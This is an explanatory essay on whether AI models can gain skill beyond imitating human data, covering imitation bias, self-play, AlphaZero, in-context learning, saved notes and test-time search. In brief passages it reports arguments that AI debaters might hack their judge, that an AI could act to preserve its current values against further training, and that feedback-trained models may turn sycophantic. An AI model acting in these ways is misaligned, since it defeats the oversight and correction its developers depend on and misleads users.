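Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside will correctly predict a prize whenever the expert opens a box. If the model has to choose, it can only pick at random, but it still predicts a prize with certainty after picking, when the correct probability is 50 per cent. The prediction is wrong because the model's choice,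 unlike the expert's, carries no information about where the prize is.

Over repeated trials, this mistake can make a model more likely to repeat something that has just failed. Ortega and colleagues give an example with five slot machines, and its numbers can be applied to tutoring. Suppose there are five ways to explain fractions, and the best one for a given child works 75 per cent of the time, while each of the others works 25 per cent of the time. Experienced teachers know their pupils, so they choose the best explanation 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model trained on transcripts of their lessons meets a new child and tries explaining fractions with pizza slices, which fails.

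Let *θ* stand for the explanation that suits the child best, *a* for the one tried and *o* for the result. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives

P(*θ* | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(*θ*) × P(*a* | *θ*) × P(*o* | *θ*, *a*)

For pizza slices, this comes to 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03. For each of the other four, it comes to 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015, or 0.06 in total. The model's confidence that pizza slices are best is therefore 0.03/0.09, or 33 per cent, up from 20 per cent before it tried them. Its confidence rises despite the failure because it treats its own guess as if it came from a teacher who knew the child, and gives that guess more weight than the failure.

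The remedy is to drop the middle factor, P(*a* | *θ*), whenever the model itself chose the action. This treats the action as an intervention, in the sense used in causal inference. The figures then become 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for pizza slices and 0.15 for each of the others, and confidence falls to 0.05/0.65, or 7.7 per cent. If the model keeps using pizza slices and they keep failing, the difference between the two calculations' results grows.

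| Failures so far | Confidence in pizza slices, own choices counted as evidence | Confidence in pizza slices, own choices treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 99% | 0.001% |

Ortega and colleagues printed three simulated 20-round runs of each kind. In two of the three uncorrected runs, the agent settled on a wrong machine. In one of those, it played that machine in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times. In all three corrected runs, the agent was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

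Nobody can delete a factor from the calculations inside a trained network, so Ortega and colleagues proposed a training method called counterfactual teaching. The model acts, and then an expert who has the hidden information reveals what they would have done at that point. Training makes the expert's action more likely, whatever the model did. Because the model chose its earlier actions without the hidden information, those actions don't help it predict what the expert would do, and it learns to rely on the results of the actions instead.

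This needs an expert on hand. Transcripts can't replace the expert, because if the recorded teacher folded paper and the model chose pizza slices, the transcript doesn't show how that child would have responded to pizza slices. Another transcript might show a child responding to them, but that child may have different needs. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described this as an open problem and pointed out that it would remain even if the records contained every possible sequence of events.

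How far this undermines the strong version depends on what the records contain. If the transcripts include the teacher's notes on each child, the teacher's choice adds no information and the mistake disappears. Lampinen's agents largely avoided the mistake because everything the expert knew about the network came from experiments that the agents could see. Human writing contains both kinds of record. The problem also occurs outside language. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a classic case from self-driving cars, in which a system that imitates human drivers may learn to brake whenever the brake light on the dashboard is already on.

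### What a model's own attempts can correct

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues found that retraining a model on its own attempts can fix a mistake it learned by imitating experts, without an expert's help. In their game, a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches. The correct settings for ten switches were the same in every game, while those for the other five changed. The experts in the training data always knew the full code. A small model that imitated them learned the ten fixed settings, but it also expected the lock to open once it had flipped the other five, as the lock always had for the experts.

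The researchers then trained the model on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures. The gap between its predictions and the true chance of success, where 0 is perfect, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. A model trained only on random attempts succeeded 0.05 per cent of the time. The model therefore got nearly all its skill in this game from the records, and training on its own attempts mostly corrected its predictions.

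That is close to the view that interaction only tests skills, but Douglas and colleagues also describe a case in which trials improve what the model does. In a game of three rounds, a player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time regardless of the later picks, and every other sequence loses. A model trained on random players and then asked to play like a winner starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, because most winners in its data did. Starting with a diamond would be better for this model because it would follow with two more, but most players in the data did not.

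Suppose the model now trains on its own winning games. In the first set of games it starts with a diamond a third of the time and always wins from there, so half of its wins begin with a diamond. Repeating the process raises the share to two thirds and then to four fifths. Douglas and colleagues proved that in games of this kind, repeated retraining leads to the best strategy.

They saw a similar improvement in noughts and crosses. A model trained on all 255,168 possible games, and asked to play like a winner, averaged 0.71 points a game when it moved first against a random opponent, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, it averaged 0.83. Since the original data already contained every possible game, retraining could only change how often each sequence of moves appeared, and so what the model predicted would follow a good move. This counts against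 the strong version even where the records are complete, but it is what we would expect if the modest version were true.

These were small models playing games, and a larger model trained on more of the same records would have the same problem. Language models show signs of a similar problem. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models working through long, simple tasks make more errors when their own earlier errors are in the context. Showing them only the most recent turns helped significantly, but prompting them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect doesn't depend on a model's size, but it goes away when models reason before they answer. A model may be treating its errors as a sign that the author of the text is careless and will make more, which would resemble Ortega's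 mistake, but the experiments don't establish that cause.

### Imitating someone who is still learning

Karnofsky's Alice raises another difficulty, because several years of original research would change how she thinks. Byrnes argues that a model can imitate what a person knows at a given time but not how the person learns over a long period. Pretraining might produce a good imitation of "Joe today", or of Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But Byrnes doubts that it can reproduce the change over that month in a way that would extend to years of building a new field.

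The argument is easiest to follow with a simpler learner, such as a program that learns the video game Breakout from nothing, changing its weights a million times as it plays. Suppose a language model watches the whole process and learns to predict each move, and then its developers freeze its weights. To keep imitating the program as it learns something new, the frozen model would have to work out what a million changes to the program's weights would do, without changing its own. Byrnes accepts that it might manage a few steps of this, but he thinks the only practical method for millions of steps is to run the learning process itself.

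Lampinen and colleagues cite some evidence against this view. A 2022 study by Laskin and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate the learning histories of other agents could then improve its own play without further training. Byrnes is skeptical of this result.

Byrnes also proposed an experiment, which he said nobody had run. Developers would remove all linear algebra from a model's training data and then put a linear algebra textbook in its context. Byrnes predicted that the model could not build on the ideas in the book, because each one depends on others that the model's weights don't contain. A commenter replied that the model could write itself simpler explanations and build on them, and that reinforcement learning could make it better at doing so. Byrnes answered that, with its weights unchanged, the model would find those explanations as hard to use as the textbook.

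Even if Byrnes is right, the strong version could hold for a very wide range of skills. He acknowledges that pretraining data covers so much that a model can do a great deal without concepts from outside it.

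## The view that new skill must come from the learner's own experience

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can make a model competent at many things but probably can't make it better than people at the important ones. Human data doesn't include theorems that nobody has proved or drugs that nobody has made, and Silver and Sutton think this gap matters more than everything the data does include. They add that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will.

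Proponents of this view argue that more text produced by the same method wouldn't help for long, because a learner soon outgrows any fixed source. They say the data has to improve as the learner does, which happens when it comes from the learner's own attempts. For example, as a model gets better at tutoring, it gets further into the lesson and meets harder questions from the child.

Silver and Sutton's argument doesn't refute Christiano's modest claim, because they don't dispute that results reach the weights through a loss. They reject the strong claim that records are enough. They also use "reinforcement learning" more loosely than most engineers do. In a footnote, they allow that adaptation to experience "may happen by any means", including in context, without changing the weights.

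### What Silver and Sutton want to change

Most AI training and use today happens in short episodes, with little or nothing carried from one to the next. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from a single stream of experience lasting months or years. An AI tutor could then work toward a student's exam next summer, and accept a lesson that goes badly today if it helps the student by spring.

They also want agents to do more than exchange text with a user. An agent might run code, operate a computer through the same interface people use, point a telescope, or control a robotic arm in a laboratory, and learn from the results.

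Rewards would also be based on measured consequences, such as exam results for a tutor, resting heart rate for a fitness adviser, or tensile strength for a system that designs materials. Silver and Sutton call these grounded rewards and prefer them to experts' predictions. An expert who marks a proposed lesson after only reading it is guessing at its effects. If the expert has never seen paper folding work, the marks will be low, and training will teach the tutor to stop suggesting it. Silver and Sutton call this limit an "impenetrable ceiling". People can still supply grounded rewards if they report what happened to them. Someone who has eaten a cake and says whether it was tasty gives a better signal than an expert who has only read the recipe.

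They also argue that human language is unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought, and that a model that copies human reasoning copies its mistakes. A model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, while one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Getting from one to the other took experiments, so their last proposal is that an agent should build a world model, which predicts the consequences of the agent's actions, and keep correcting it against what happens.

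The historical argument doesn't show that new skill must come from the learner's own experience. Somebody had to do the experiments, but it didn't have to be the person who had the new idea. Einstein, for example, worked largely from other people's measurements. A model that reads this year's experimental results is in a similar position, and the strong version of the view doesn't settle whether it can do what Einstein did with them.

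### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and move 37

The best evidence for Silver and Sutton's view comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by learning to predict the moves in a large collection of human games, much as a language model learns to predict text. It then improved by playing against copies of itself. DeepMind also used those games to train a network to judge who was winning. During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks with a search through possible continuations. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in five straight games (Heaven, 2016, *Cleverness isn't everything for a gaming artificial intelligence*). In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one (Maclean's, *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ*).

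On move 37 of the second game against Lee, AlphaGo placed a stone further from the edge than strong players normally would at that stage. *AlphaGo and Our Dystopian AI Future* (2016) quotes Fan Hui's reaction from WIRED: "It's not a human move. I've never seen a human play this move." AlphaGo estimated, from what it had learned from human games, that a person would play it about one time in 10,000. A system that only imitated people would almost never have chosen it. AlphaGo did because its search, and an evaluation of who was winning that it had learned from self-play, outweighed that low probability.

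People often cite AlphaGo's move 37 as proof that a machine can find good ideas outside human practice. It is reasonably good evidence for that claim, but poor evidence that human data holds a learner back, because AlphaGo had started from human data. Human players can also make baffling moves. Lee's move 78 decided the fourth game, the only one he won, and the London Review of Books (2016) describes it as "a moment of apparently inexplicable intuition".

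The case for doing without human data rests on AlphaGo's successors. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, saw no human games, and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In each position, a network suggests moves and forecasts the winner. A search then uses the rules to try out the suggestions several moves ahead and usually settles on something better. When the game is over, gradient descent reduces this loss for each position:

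*L* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

Here *z* is the result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the network's forecast of it. For each possible move, *π* is the share of the search's effort that went to that move, and *p* is the probability the network gave it. The formula omits a further term that keeps the weights small. The network learns to suggest immediately what the search found by looking ahead, so the next search starts from better suggestions. Each game affects the weights only through *z* and *π*, as Christiano would expect. Yet the skill in the finished network came from games that nobody had played before. Silver and Sutton point out that AlphaZero's strategies have since changed how people play chess and Go.

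They also cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements in a formal language a computer can check. In 2024 it reached the standard of a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had generated 100 million proofs by trial and error, but it started with about 100,000 human proofs.

### What Go provides

Go has exact rules, so a computer can simulate it perfectly, play millions of games for the price of electricity, and know for certain who won. AlphaZero's search needed those rules to work out what each move would lead to, so Harris (2025) is mistaken in writing, in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, that nobody taught AlphaZero the rules. A tutor has no such rules for predicting how a child will respond to an explanation.

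A less obvious advantage of self-play is that it keeps the success rate near 50 per cent, from the first random game to the last expert one. When a program plays a copy of itself, one side wins and the other loses, however badly both play, and the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner. At that success rate, there is only a 0.2 per cent chance that all ten attempts in a group will have the same result, which would produce no update. By contrast, when a model tries to cure a disease, every early attempt can fail.

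Silver and Sutton concede that game-playing agents did not progress from simulations with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined rewards. Language models did gain the ability to handle such problems by learning from human text, but in Silver and Sutton's account they lost the ability to discover things for themselves. They hope that agents that act in the world can have both abilities.

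For tasks with no built-in score, they propose using the many things that can be measured in the world, such as exam results, sales, error rates and energy use. For a broad goal such as "help me learn Spanish", a separate network would choose and combine the relevant measurements into one reward, and the user's satisfaction would gradually correct that network. A small amount of human feedback would then steer a large amount of trial and error. The scheme is an untested sketch, and it still relies on human judgement. If the user can't tell that the Spanish exam has become a poor measure of Spanish, nothing in the scheme will correct the reward. They acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

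The physicists on a panel with Silver in September 2025 had a more practical worry, Harris reports. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad described the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. A learning system could in principle take over from the person who controls them, but one bad trial would send the beam into the wall and melt the pipe. Kyle Cranmer added that real experiments, unlike games of Go, take time and money even when nothing breaks. Silver agreed that the method isn't always the right one, and recommended it where small mistakes can teach a system to avoid big ones. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't cover tasks in which the first serious mistake would leave no chance to try again.

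### Why language models start from human text

A newly created network produces random tokens. Suppose a task calls for one particular answer of 20 tokens, and the network has a vocabulary of 40,000. The chance of producing that answer at random is 1 in 40,000²⁰, or about 1 in 10⁹². Even if a trillion different wordings were accepted, the chance would be only about 1 in 10⁸⁰. Every attempt fails, so reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce.

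Now suppose pretraining has raised the probability of each correct token to 0.8. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent, and a group of 64 attempts has a slightly better than even chance of containing a success for the reward to reinforce. According to *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, an essay that draws on experience of training language models, current practice is to use imitation to get the model's pass rate above zero and then have the model learn from its own attempts, which works best because its strengths differ from those of people. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, known for learning to reason without first imitating worked solutions, began as a pretrained base model.

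Some researchers think the head start from pretraining on text does lasting damage. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that predicting text rewards a model for exploiting correlations between words instead of learning the reasoning that produced them. From examples like "5 + 3 = 8", a model may learn that an equals sign tends to follow a plus sign and a number, but never learn to add. In their view, later reinforcement learning then starts from a poor solution and has trouble moving away from it. They compare today's language models to AlphaGo, which first trained on human games, and call for a counterpart to AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself.

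To test the comparison, they trained agents to play Go on a small 9×9 board. An agent trained by reinforcement learning alone won every game against one that had only imitated the games of 100 top players. Other agents were trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with a penalty, like the one in GRPO, for drifting from what they had learned by imitation. The agent trained by reinforcement learning alone won 92 per cent of games against these agents when the penalty was strict (0.5) and 66 per cent when it was looser (0.1).

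The trend suggests that the penalty caused most of the harm. Han and colleagues themselves expect that with no penalty and unlimited training, both kinds of agent would play equally well. They say they keep the comparison because language models trained without a penalty tend to drift into gibberish that still earns reward. That was too pessimistic, since the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning with no such penalty.

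Their experiment with a language model is less relevant. The model had to choose which of four vectors was at right angles to a given one. The starting model, with 1.5 billion weights, got 89 per cent of the test questions right, and reinforcement learning raised this to 93 per cent. Training it to imitate bare answers before reinforcement learning lowered the score to 80 per cent, although it got every training question right. It had learned to answer without working anything out, so the later training had no reasoning to reinforce. This is a good argument against training on answers with the working removed. But all three versions had the same ordinary pretraining, so the test can't show what pretraining did.

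They also found that language models of 2024 averaged only 12 and 29 per cent when writing simple programs in two obscure programming languages. They report that OpenAI's o1, the only model with extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, did by far the best. But in the second language, GPT-4o printed short words more reliably than o1, and no model scored above 2 per cent on the two harder tasks.

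Han and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning from scratch on natural language is infeasible, so they propose that a model first learn on artificial puzzles with very few symbols. With ten symbols and answers five symbols long, a random attempt succeeds on average once in 100,000 tries, which a computer can manage. The puzzles would then get harder and the vocabulary larger. Finally, developers would keep the middle layers of the network, in the hope that general reasoning has formed there, and fit new input and output layers for language. Han and colleagues cite studies in which training on computer code before ordinary text helped. They don't know which puzzles to use or whether the skill would transfer, and badly chosen puzzles could narrow a model's thinking just as they believe human text does.

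### A company that plans to start from nothing

Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on the bolder form of this idea. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the London company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. Its stated mission is to create superintelligence, which it plans to do through reinforcement learning. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describe a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining or imitation. EQT Ventures' *On a mission to make first contact with superintelligence* adds that such a system would begin with basic motor skills and could then rediscover language, science and mathematics.

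This view goes well beyond the 2025 paper, whose own example from mathematics began with human proofs. EQT Ventures defends the view by pointing to evolution, which produced minds with no earlier intelligence to copy. Evolution shows that this is possible, but it took billions of years and an immense number of lives, so a company needs some reason to think it can succeed in far less time and with far fewer trials. AlphaZero provides such a reason for board games.

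A learner could work out arithmetic alone, but it couldn't rediscover English without hearing people or reading what they wrote, because no solitary experiment would reveal that the English word for 4 is "four". Silver and Sutton partly anticipate this problem when they remark that experience and human data aren't exact opposites, since a dog learns only from experience, but its experience includes people. If a superlearner may read a library as part of exploring the world, the difference from pretraining lies in how it learns from the books, and is smaller than "no human data" suggests.

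### A world too large to simulate

Sutton and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company, Oak Lab, make another argument, the "big world hypothesis", in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's beliefs are always approximations that it has to keep updating. On this view, a model with frozen weights is always somewhat out of date, and synthetic data is "a big mistake".

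A tutor with limited memory can do better by adjusting to recent results than by sticking to one method. Suppose paper folding works for 80 per cent of children at one school and 20 per cent at another, pizza slices do the reverse, and the tutor can't represent what makes the schools different. Any fixed choice succeeds half the time on average. A tutor that adjusts will soon succeed close to 80 per cent of the time at either school, and will adjust again when it moves. It needs no more memory, because it only has to track which method works at its current school.

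Size alone doesn't establish the conclusion. Go has far more positions than any network could store, yet AlphaZero played superbly with fixed weights because what it had learned carried over to positions it had never seen. But the rules of Go never change, and Sutton and Javed's argument is strongest where conditions shift, or differ from place to place in ways the model can't capture. Their argument also doesn't establish that the model must update its weights, since the tutor could keep its recent results in a note.

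There is also a practical obstacle, catastrophic forgetting, in which networks that keep training tend to lose what they learned earlier. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backprop algorithm. If this doesn't hold at the scale of a large language model, continually updating the weights will make the model lose old skills as it gains new ones.

The hypothesis poses a problem for part of Silver's programme. *The Shape of the Ask*, an essay about Silver's views, reports that in an April 2026 WIRED interview he named simulated experience as one way such systems would learn. If no simulator is ever big enough, skills learned in simulation will still need correcting in the real world, where trials are slow. Silver and Sutton acknowledged in 2025 that such trials are slow, and welcomed this as a possible limit on how fast AI could improve itself.

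### Trial and error over thoughts

Steven Byrnes, who doubts that a model can imitate years of learning, separately argues that trial and error can happen entirely in thought. A person looking for a new proof has nobody to copy, so they try one line of thought after another, dropping those that lead nowhere. Byrnes calls this "RL-on-thoughts", in which the actions are thoughts and the thinker keeps the ones that seem to help. Since a thought can only help toward some goal, he concludes that a system able to find new ideas must be trying to achieve something.

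Byrnes thinks an idea can be tested either by gathering new evidence from outside or by asking whether it is plausible, elegant, and consistent with itself and with what is already known. Alfour's tutor might use the second method to reject six of its ten techniques before a child saw them. AlphaZero's search also discards moves without playing them, although it can rely on exact rules, while the tutor has only a sense of what children are like.

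Byrnes argued from this, in an online discussion of debate, a safety proposal in which two AI systems argue before a judge, that debaters who search over thoughts for ways to win will probably think of hacking the judge. If they don't search like that, Byrnes doubted that they would be capable enough to make much difference to the world. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that people are very capable without "trying" in any such ruthless sense. Byrnes then withdrew part of the argument as a false dichotomy, since a system could try to win while keeping to the spirit of the rules. But Byrnes still held that the system must be trying to do something, and still put the chance of a destructive motive, in the most straightforward version of debate, above 50 per cent, while Shah put it at perhaps 30 per cent.

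The premise about search is easier to accept than the forecast about motives, but it doesn't explain where the ability to search comes from. Lampinen's agents learned to run experiments purely by imitating an expert's, and a model might learn to try out and discard thoughts from the writing of the many people who have recorded their own. Byrnes's objection to imitating a learner would also apply here if the discoveries had to build on one another for years.

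## The view that trials can teach without changing the weights

Alfour expected that a model trained on enough real tasks would eventually start developing new heuristics quickly without storing them in its weights, and that the training objective would constrain those heuristics much less.

Alfour called this turning point "General Intelligence", a concept Christiano said he hated. Christiano preferred to talk about particular behaviours, such as thinking of a new strategy, testing it by reasoning and experiment, and using whichever strategy looks best. He saw nothing magical or unique about that ability, and Alfour agreed. The claim therefore requires a model that can find a technique, test it and keep using it without any weight update, but it doesn't require a sudden leap.

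### Culture and the genome

Nate Soares similarly expected many of an AI's gains in ability to come from outside training, just as much of what people can do today comes from culture and textbooks and not from their genes. He wrote an imagined dialogue in which a character based on the researcher Vivek Hebbar argues that every gradient teaches an AI both how to get things done and what its developers value, so ability and good aims should grow together. Soares replied that this assumes all the AI's gains come from training.

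In this comparison, gradient descent corresponds to evolution and the weights to the genome. Evolution never selected for aircraft design, but it produced brains that can learn engineering. Soares expected an AI to gain abilities in the same way, but did not expect good aims to come with them.

One commenter replied that developers, unlike evolution, can keep updating a model's weights while the model is learning from an episode. Evolution could change only the genome, based on how whole lives turned out, so it had very little influence over what people learned during their lives. The commenter accepted that well-aimed gradients early in training would offer little reassurance if most later learning came from a process nobody understood. But an AI that starts to consider how its actions will affect its own future values may try to preserve the values it already has. The commenter thought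 it would be much better for this to happen while gradient descent was still the main source of the AI's abilities.

The comparison also leaves out that studying a textbook changes a person's brain. People have genes, books, and brains that learning alters, but a model with frozen weights has nothing that corresponds to the altered brain. Another commenter thought that gradient descent in a future AI would resemble learning within a lifetime more than evolution. If so, a person's grasp of a textbook corresponds to something in the weights, and human culture is weak evidence about how much a model could learn with its weights frozen.

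### Adapting within the context

A trial during use adds to the model's context, and the same weights give different output probabilities when the context changes. If a child doesn't follow an explanation that uses pizza slices, the model can therefore stop using them without any change to its weights.

Remembering failures can reduce the number of attempts a model needs, even if its weights don't change. Suppose that one of ten techniques works and the model picks among them at random. It needs ten attempts on average if it forgets each failure, but only 5.5 on average, and never more than ten, if it remembers which techniques failed and doesn't repeat them. It can do better if a failure reveals something about the techniques it hasn't tried.

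Models don't always use this information well. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 and three versions of Gemini 2.5 hard problems in mathematics, programming and logic. After each wrong answer, a teacher model that could see the solution gave a hint. The models still failed many problems after several hints. On one differential equation, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer three times despite precise corrections, the last time without any visible reasoning. Newer models may well do better, but the example shows that a model can have a correction in its context and still not learn from it.

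Klissarov and colleagues then trained models to use hints, a method they call RL²F. A student model attempts a mathematics problem. If it fails, the teacher, which can be the same model with the reference solution added to its context, points out the mistake without revealing the answer. The student then tries again. It gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer before its turns run out and 0 if it doesn't, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights. (In checks on the earlier experiment, the teacher gave the solution away about 0.3 per cent of the time.)

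The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash this way on mathematics alone, then tested it on other subjects with a teacher. Its score rose from 42 to 56 per cent on language puzzles, from 33.3 to 37.0 on competitive programming, and from 20.5 to 23.6 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with one attempt per problem, left all three scores almost unchanged. On ten tasks without a teacher, the model trained the new way gained about five points on average. Its maze-solving score rose from 75 to 87.5 per cent, but its code-editing score fell from 21.3 to 18.7.

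This is a modest version of what Alfour described, and it began the way Christiano described. Gradient descent built a heuristic for using feedback because that heuristic raised the reward. The model then used it in mazes, where no loss was applied to what it learned. Training had shaped how the model responded to evidence but did not control what evidence it would meet later. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledged that a model that adapts readily to feedback may also become sycophantic, deferring to users who are wrong.

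They also acknowledged that they had found no way to make permanent what the model learns in a conversation. A tutor trained by RL²F would become better at responding to a confused child, but it would still know nothing about paper folding when it met the next child. Song and colleagues, by contrast, trained the content of critiques into the weights so that the model would need fewer critiques.

### What notes can carry

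A saved note can carry the lesson to the next session, and it works much faster than a policy gradient. In the simplified example with ten techniques, one large training step raised the chance of trying paper folding from 10 to 13.4 per cent. A note to "start with paper folding" could raise it to nearly 100 per cent after a single success. Every other copy of the model can read the same note at once, and so can a newer model with different weights.

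That speed is also a weakness, because one success may be luck. Suppose again that there are five explanations, and that the best one for a child works 75 per cent of the time while each of the others works 25 per cent of the time. If a model picks pizza slices at random and they work, the probability that they are the best explanation is

(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.43

If the model noted that pizza slices were the best explanation for this child, the note would therefore be wrong more often than right. A careful model would record how many times it had tried each explanation and with whom. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem by averaging over many episodes.

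Developers can train a model to take better notes by giving it a task, letting it write notes, giving it a second task with those notes in its context, and basing the reward on how well it does on both tasks. Without some arrangement like this, training does not favour notes that are useful later.

One argument for storing lessons as text, made in Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, is that knowledge in the weights is so entangled that adding to it risks catastrophic forgetting, whereas adding a document leaves the other documents unchanged. But a note has no effect unless it is loaded into the model's context. After years of work, an AI tutor's notes might no longer fit, and something would have to choose which ones to load. The model must also understand the notes, and Byrnes doubts that it could if they relied on many new concepts that weren't in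 its weights.

Some skills are hard to write down. An experienced teacher may notice from a child's pause when to stop talking. "Watch for pauses" summarizes that skill accurately, but reading it doesn't give someone the skill. This is one reason people still want models that keep learning by changing their weights. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

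### Search with a fixed model

Trials can also produce better and better solutions to one problem while the model that proposes them stays the same. A developer supplies a description of the problem, a starting solution and a program that scores solutions. The system then repeats a short cycle:

1. It picks an earlier solution from an archive, usually favouring those with high scores.
2. It puts that solution and its score into the model's context.
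3. The model writes a changed version.
4. The scoring program tests the new version, and the system adds it to the archive if it is good enough.

After thousands of cycles, the archive may contain something far better than the model could have written in one attempt. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used this approach to find new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve (2025) extended it with a general-purpose coding model. It improved on several human records in mathematics using Gemini 2.0 models with frozen weights.

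Christiano's remark about interaction applies to this kind of search almost as well as to gradient descent. Interacting with the world matters because it tests the variants, and the score determines which ones survive. The developer's objective therefore constrains the archive tightly even though no weights change. Alfour's worry is stronger when a model decides for itself whether a technique has worked, as it must when tutoring a child without a scoring program.

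The search can use written feedback, not just a score. In Feedback Descent, a method from Stanford AI Lab, an evaluator writes what is good and bad about each candidate, and a language model with fixed weights revises the best candidates using all the comments so far. The researchers ran this for up to 1,000 rounds.

One test of Feedback Descent was to design molecules that bind to a given protein. In the paper's example, one molecule scores 5.04 and another 4.24, which shows only that the first is better overall. The written breakdown adds that the first is more drug-like but binds more weakly because it lacks a basic amine, a nitrogen-containing group that helps the second attach to the protein. A chemist who read this would try adding an amine to the first molecule. On several proteins, Feedback Descent found molecules that scored higher than 99.9 per cent of those in a database of 260,000.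 Docking simulations estimate how strongly a molecule binds, and Feedback Descent needed on average 3.8 times fewer of them than REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method built for designing molecules.

Feedback Descent also applies its method to improving the prompts that tell a model how to do a task. Across four tasks, including answering questions that take several steps of research, the method did better than GRPO and about as well as GEPA (2025), which evolves a population of prompts.

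These comparisons don't show that it is better to store what is learned from a trial in text than in weights. Feedback Descent received a detailed report on each molecule, while a conventional reinforcement learning method receives a number. Its language model had also already been trained on a lot of chemistry text. Song and colleagues found that written critiques can improve a model through its weights too, so some of the advantage probably comes from the richer feedback and would remain if the lessons were stored in the weights.

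### Changing the weights for one problem

Dynamic evaluation, in which a model keeps training while it is in use, is an old technique. According to the web page *dynamic evaluation*, it fell out of fashion partly because developers wanted models that were simple to deploy. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) revived the idea for hard research problems in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, with a method called TTT-Discover. It keeps an archive of solutions, as AlphaEvolve does, but also trains the model on its own attempts at the problem.

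The method needs an unusual training objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but someone who wants one record-breaking solution doesn't care about the average. TTT-Discover instead maximizes

*J* = log E[e^(*βR*)]

Here *R* is an attempt's score, E means the average over attempts, and *β* sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. Suppose one approach always scores 5, while another scores 10 once in ten attempts and 0 otherwise. Their averages are 5 and 1, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the first. With *β* = 1, *J* is 5 for the first and about 7.7 for the second, so TTT-Discover favours the second. With *β* = 0.1, *J* is 0.5 for the first and about 0.16 for the second, so it favours the first. The system adjusts *β* during training because a large value makes early training unstable, while a small one gives too little signal later, when improvements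 are tiny.

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. Each run had 50 training steps of 512 attempts, or 25,600 attempts in total, and cost around $500. One problem, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1955, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two sets of equal size so that no difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs too often. The other two problems in the table are inequalities about functions. A solution to any of the three proves a bound that anyone can check.

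| Method | Do the weights change? | Erdős problem (lower is better) | First inequality (lower is better) | Second inequality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | – | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
| AlphaEvolve, later version | No | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve | No | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| Best of 25,600 separate attempts | No | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
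| TTT-Discover | Yes | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |

The methods in the last three rows are the most comparable because they used the same model and the same number of attempts. Of these, TTT-Discover did best on all three problems. Its lead over AlphaEvolve may be partly due to the choice of model or the number of attempts, since 25,600 separate attempts by the fixed model also beat AlphaEvolve on the Erdős problem.

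The gap was much larger in a competition to speed up TriMul, a calculation used in predicting protein structures. On one type of chip, TTT-Discover's program took 1,161 microseconds, the best of 25,600 separate attempts took 5,390, and the best human program took 1,371. In a second programming competition, TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human entry.

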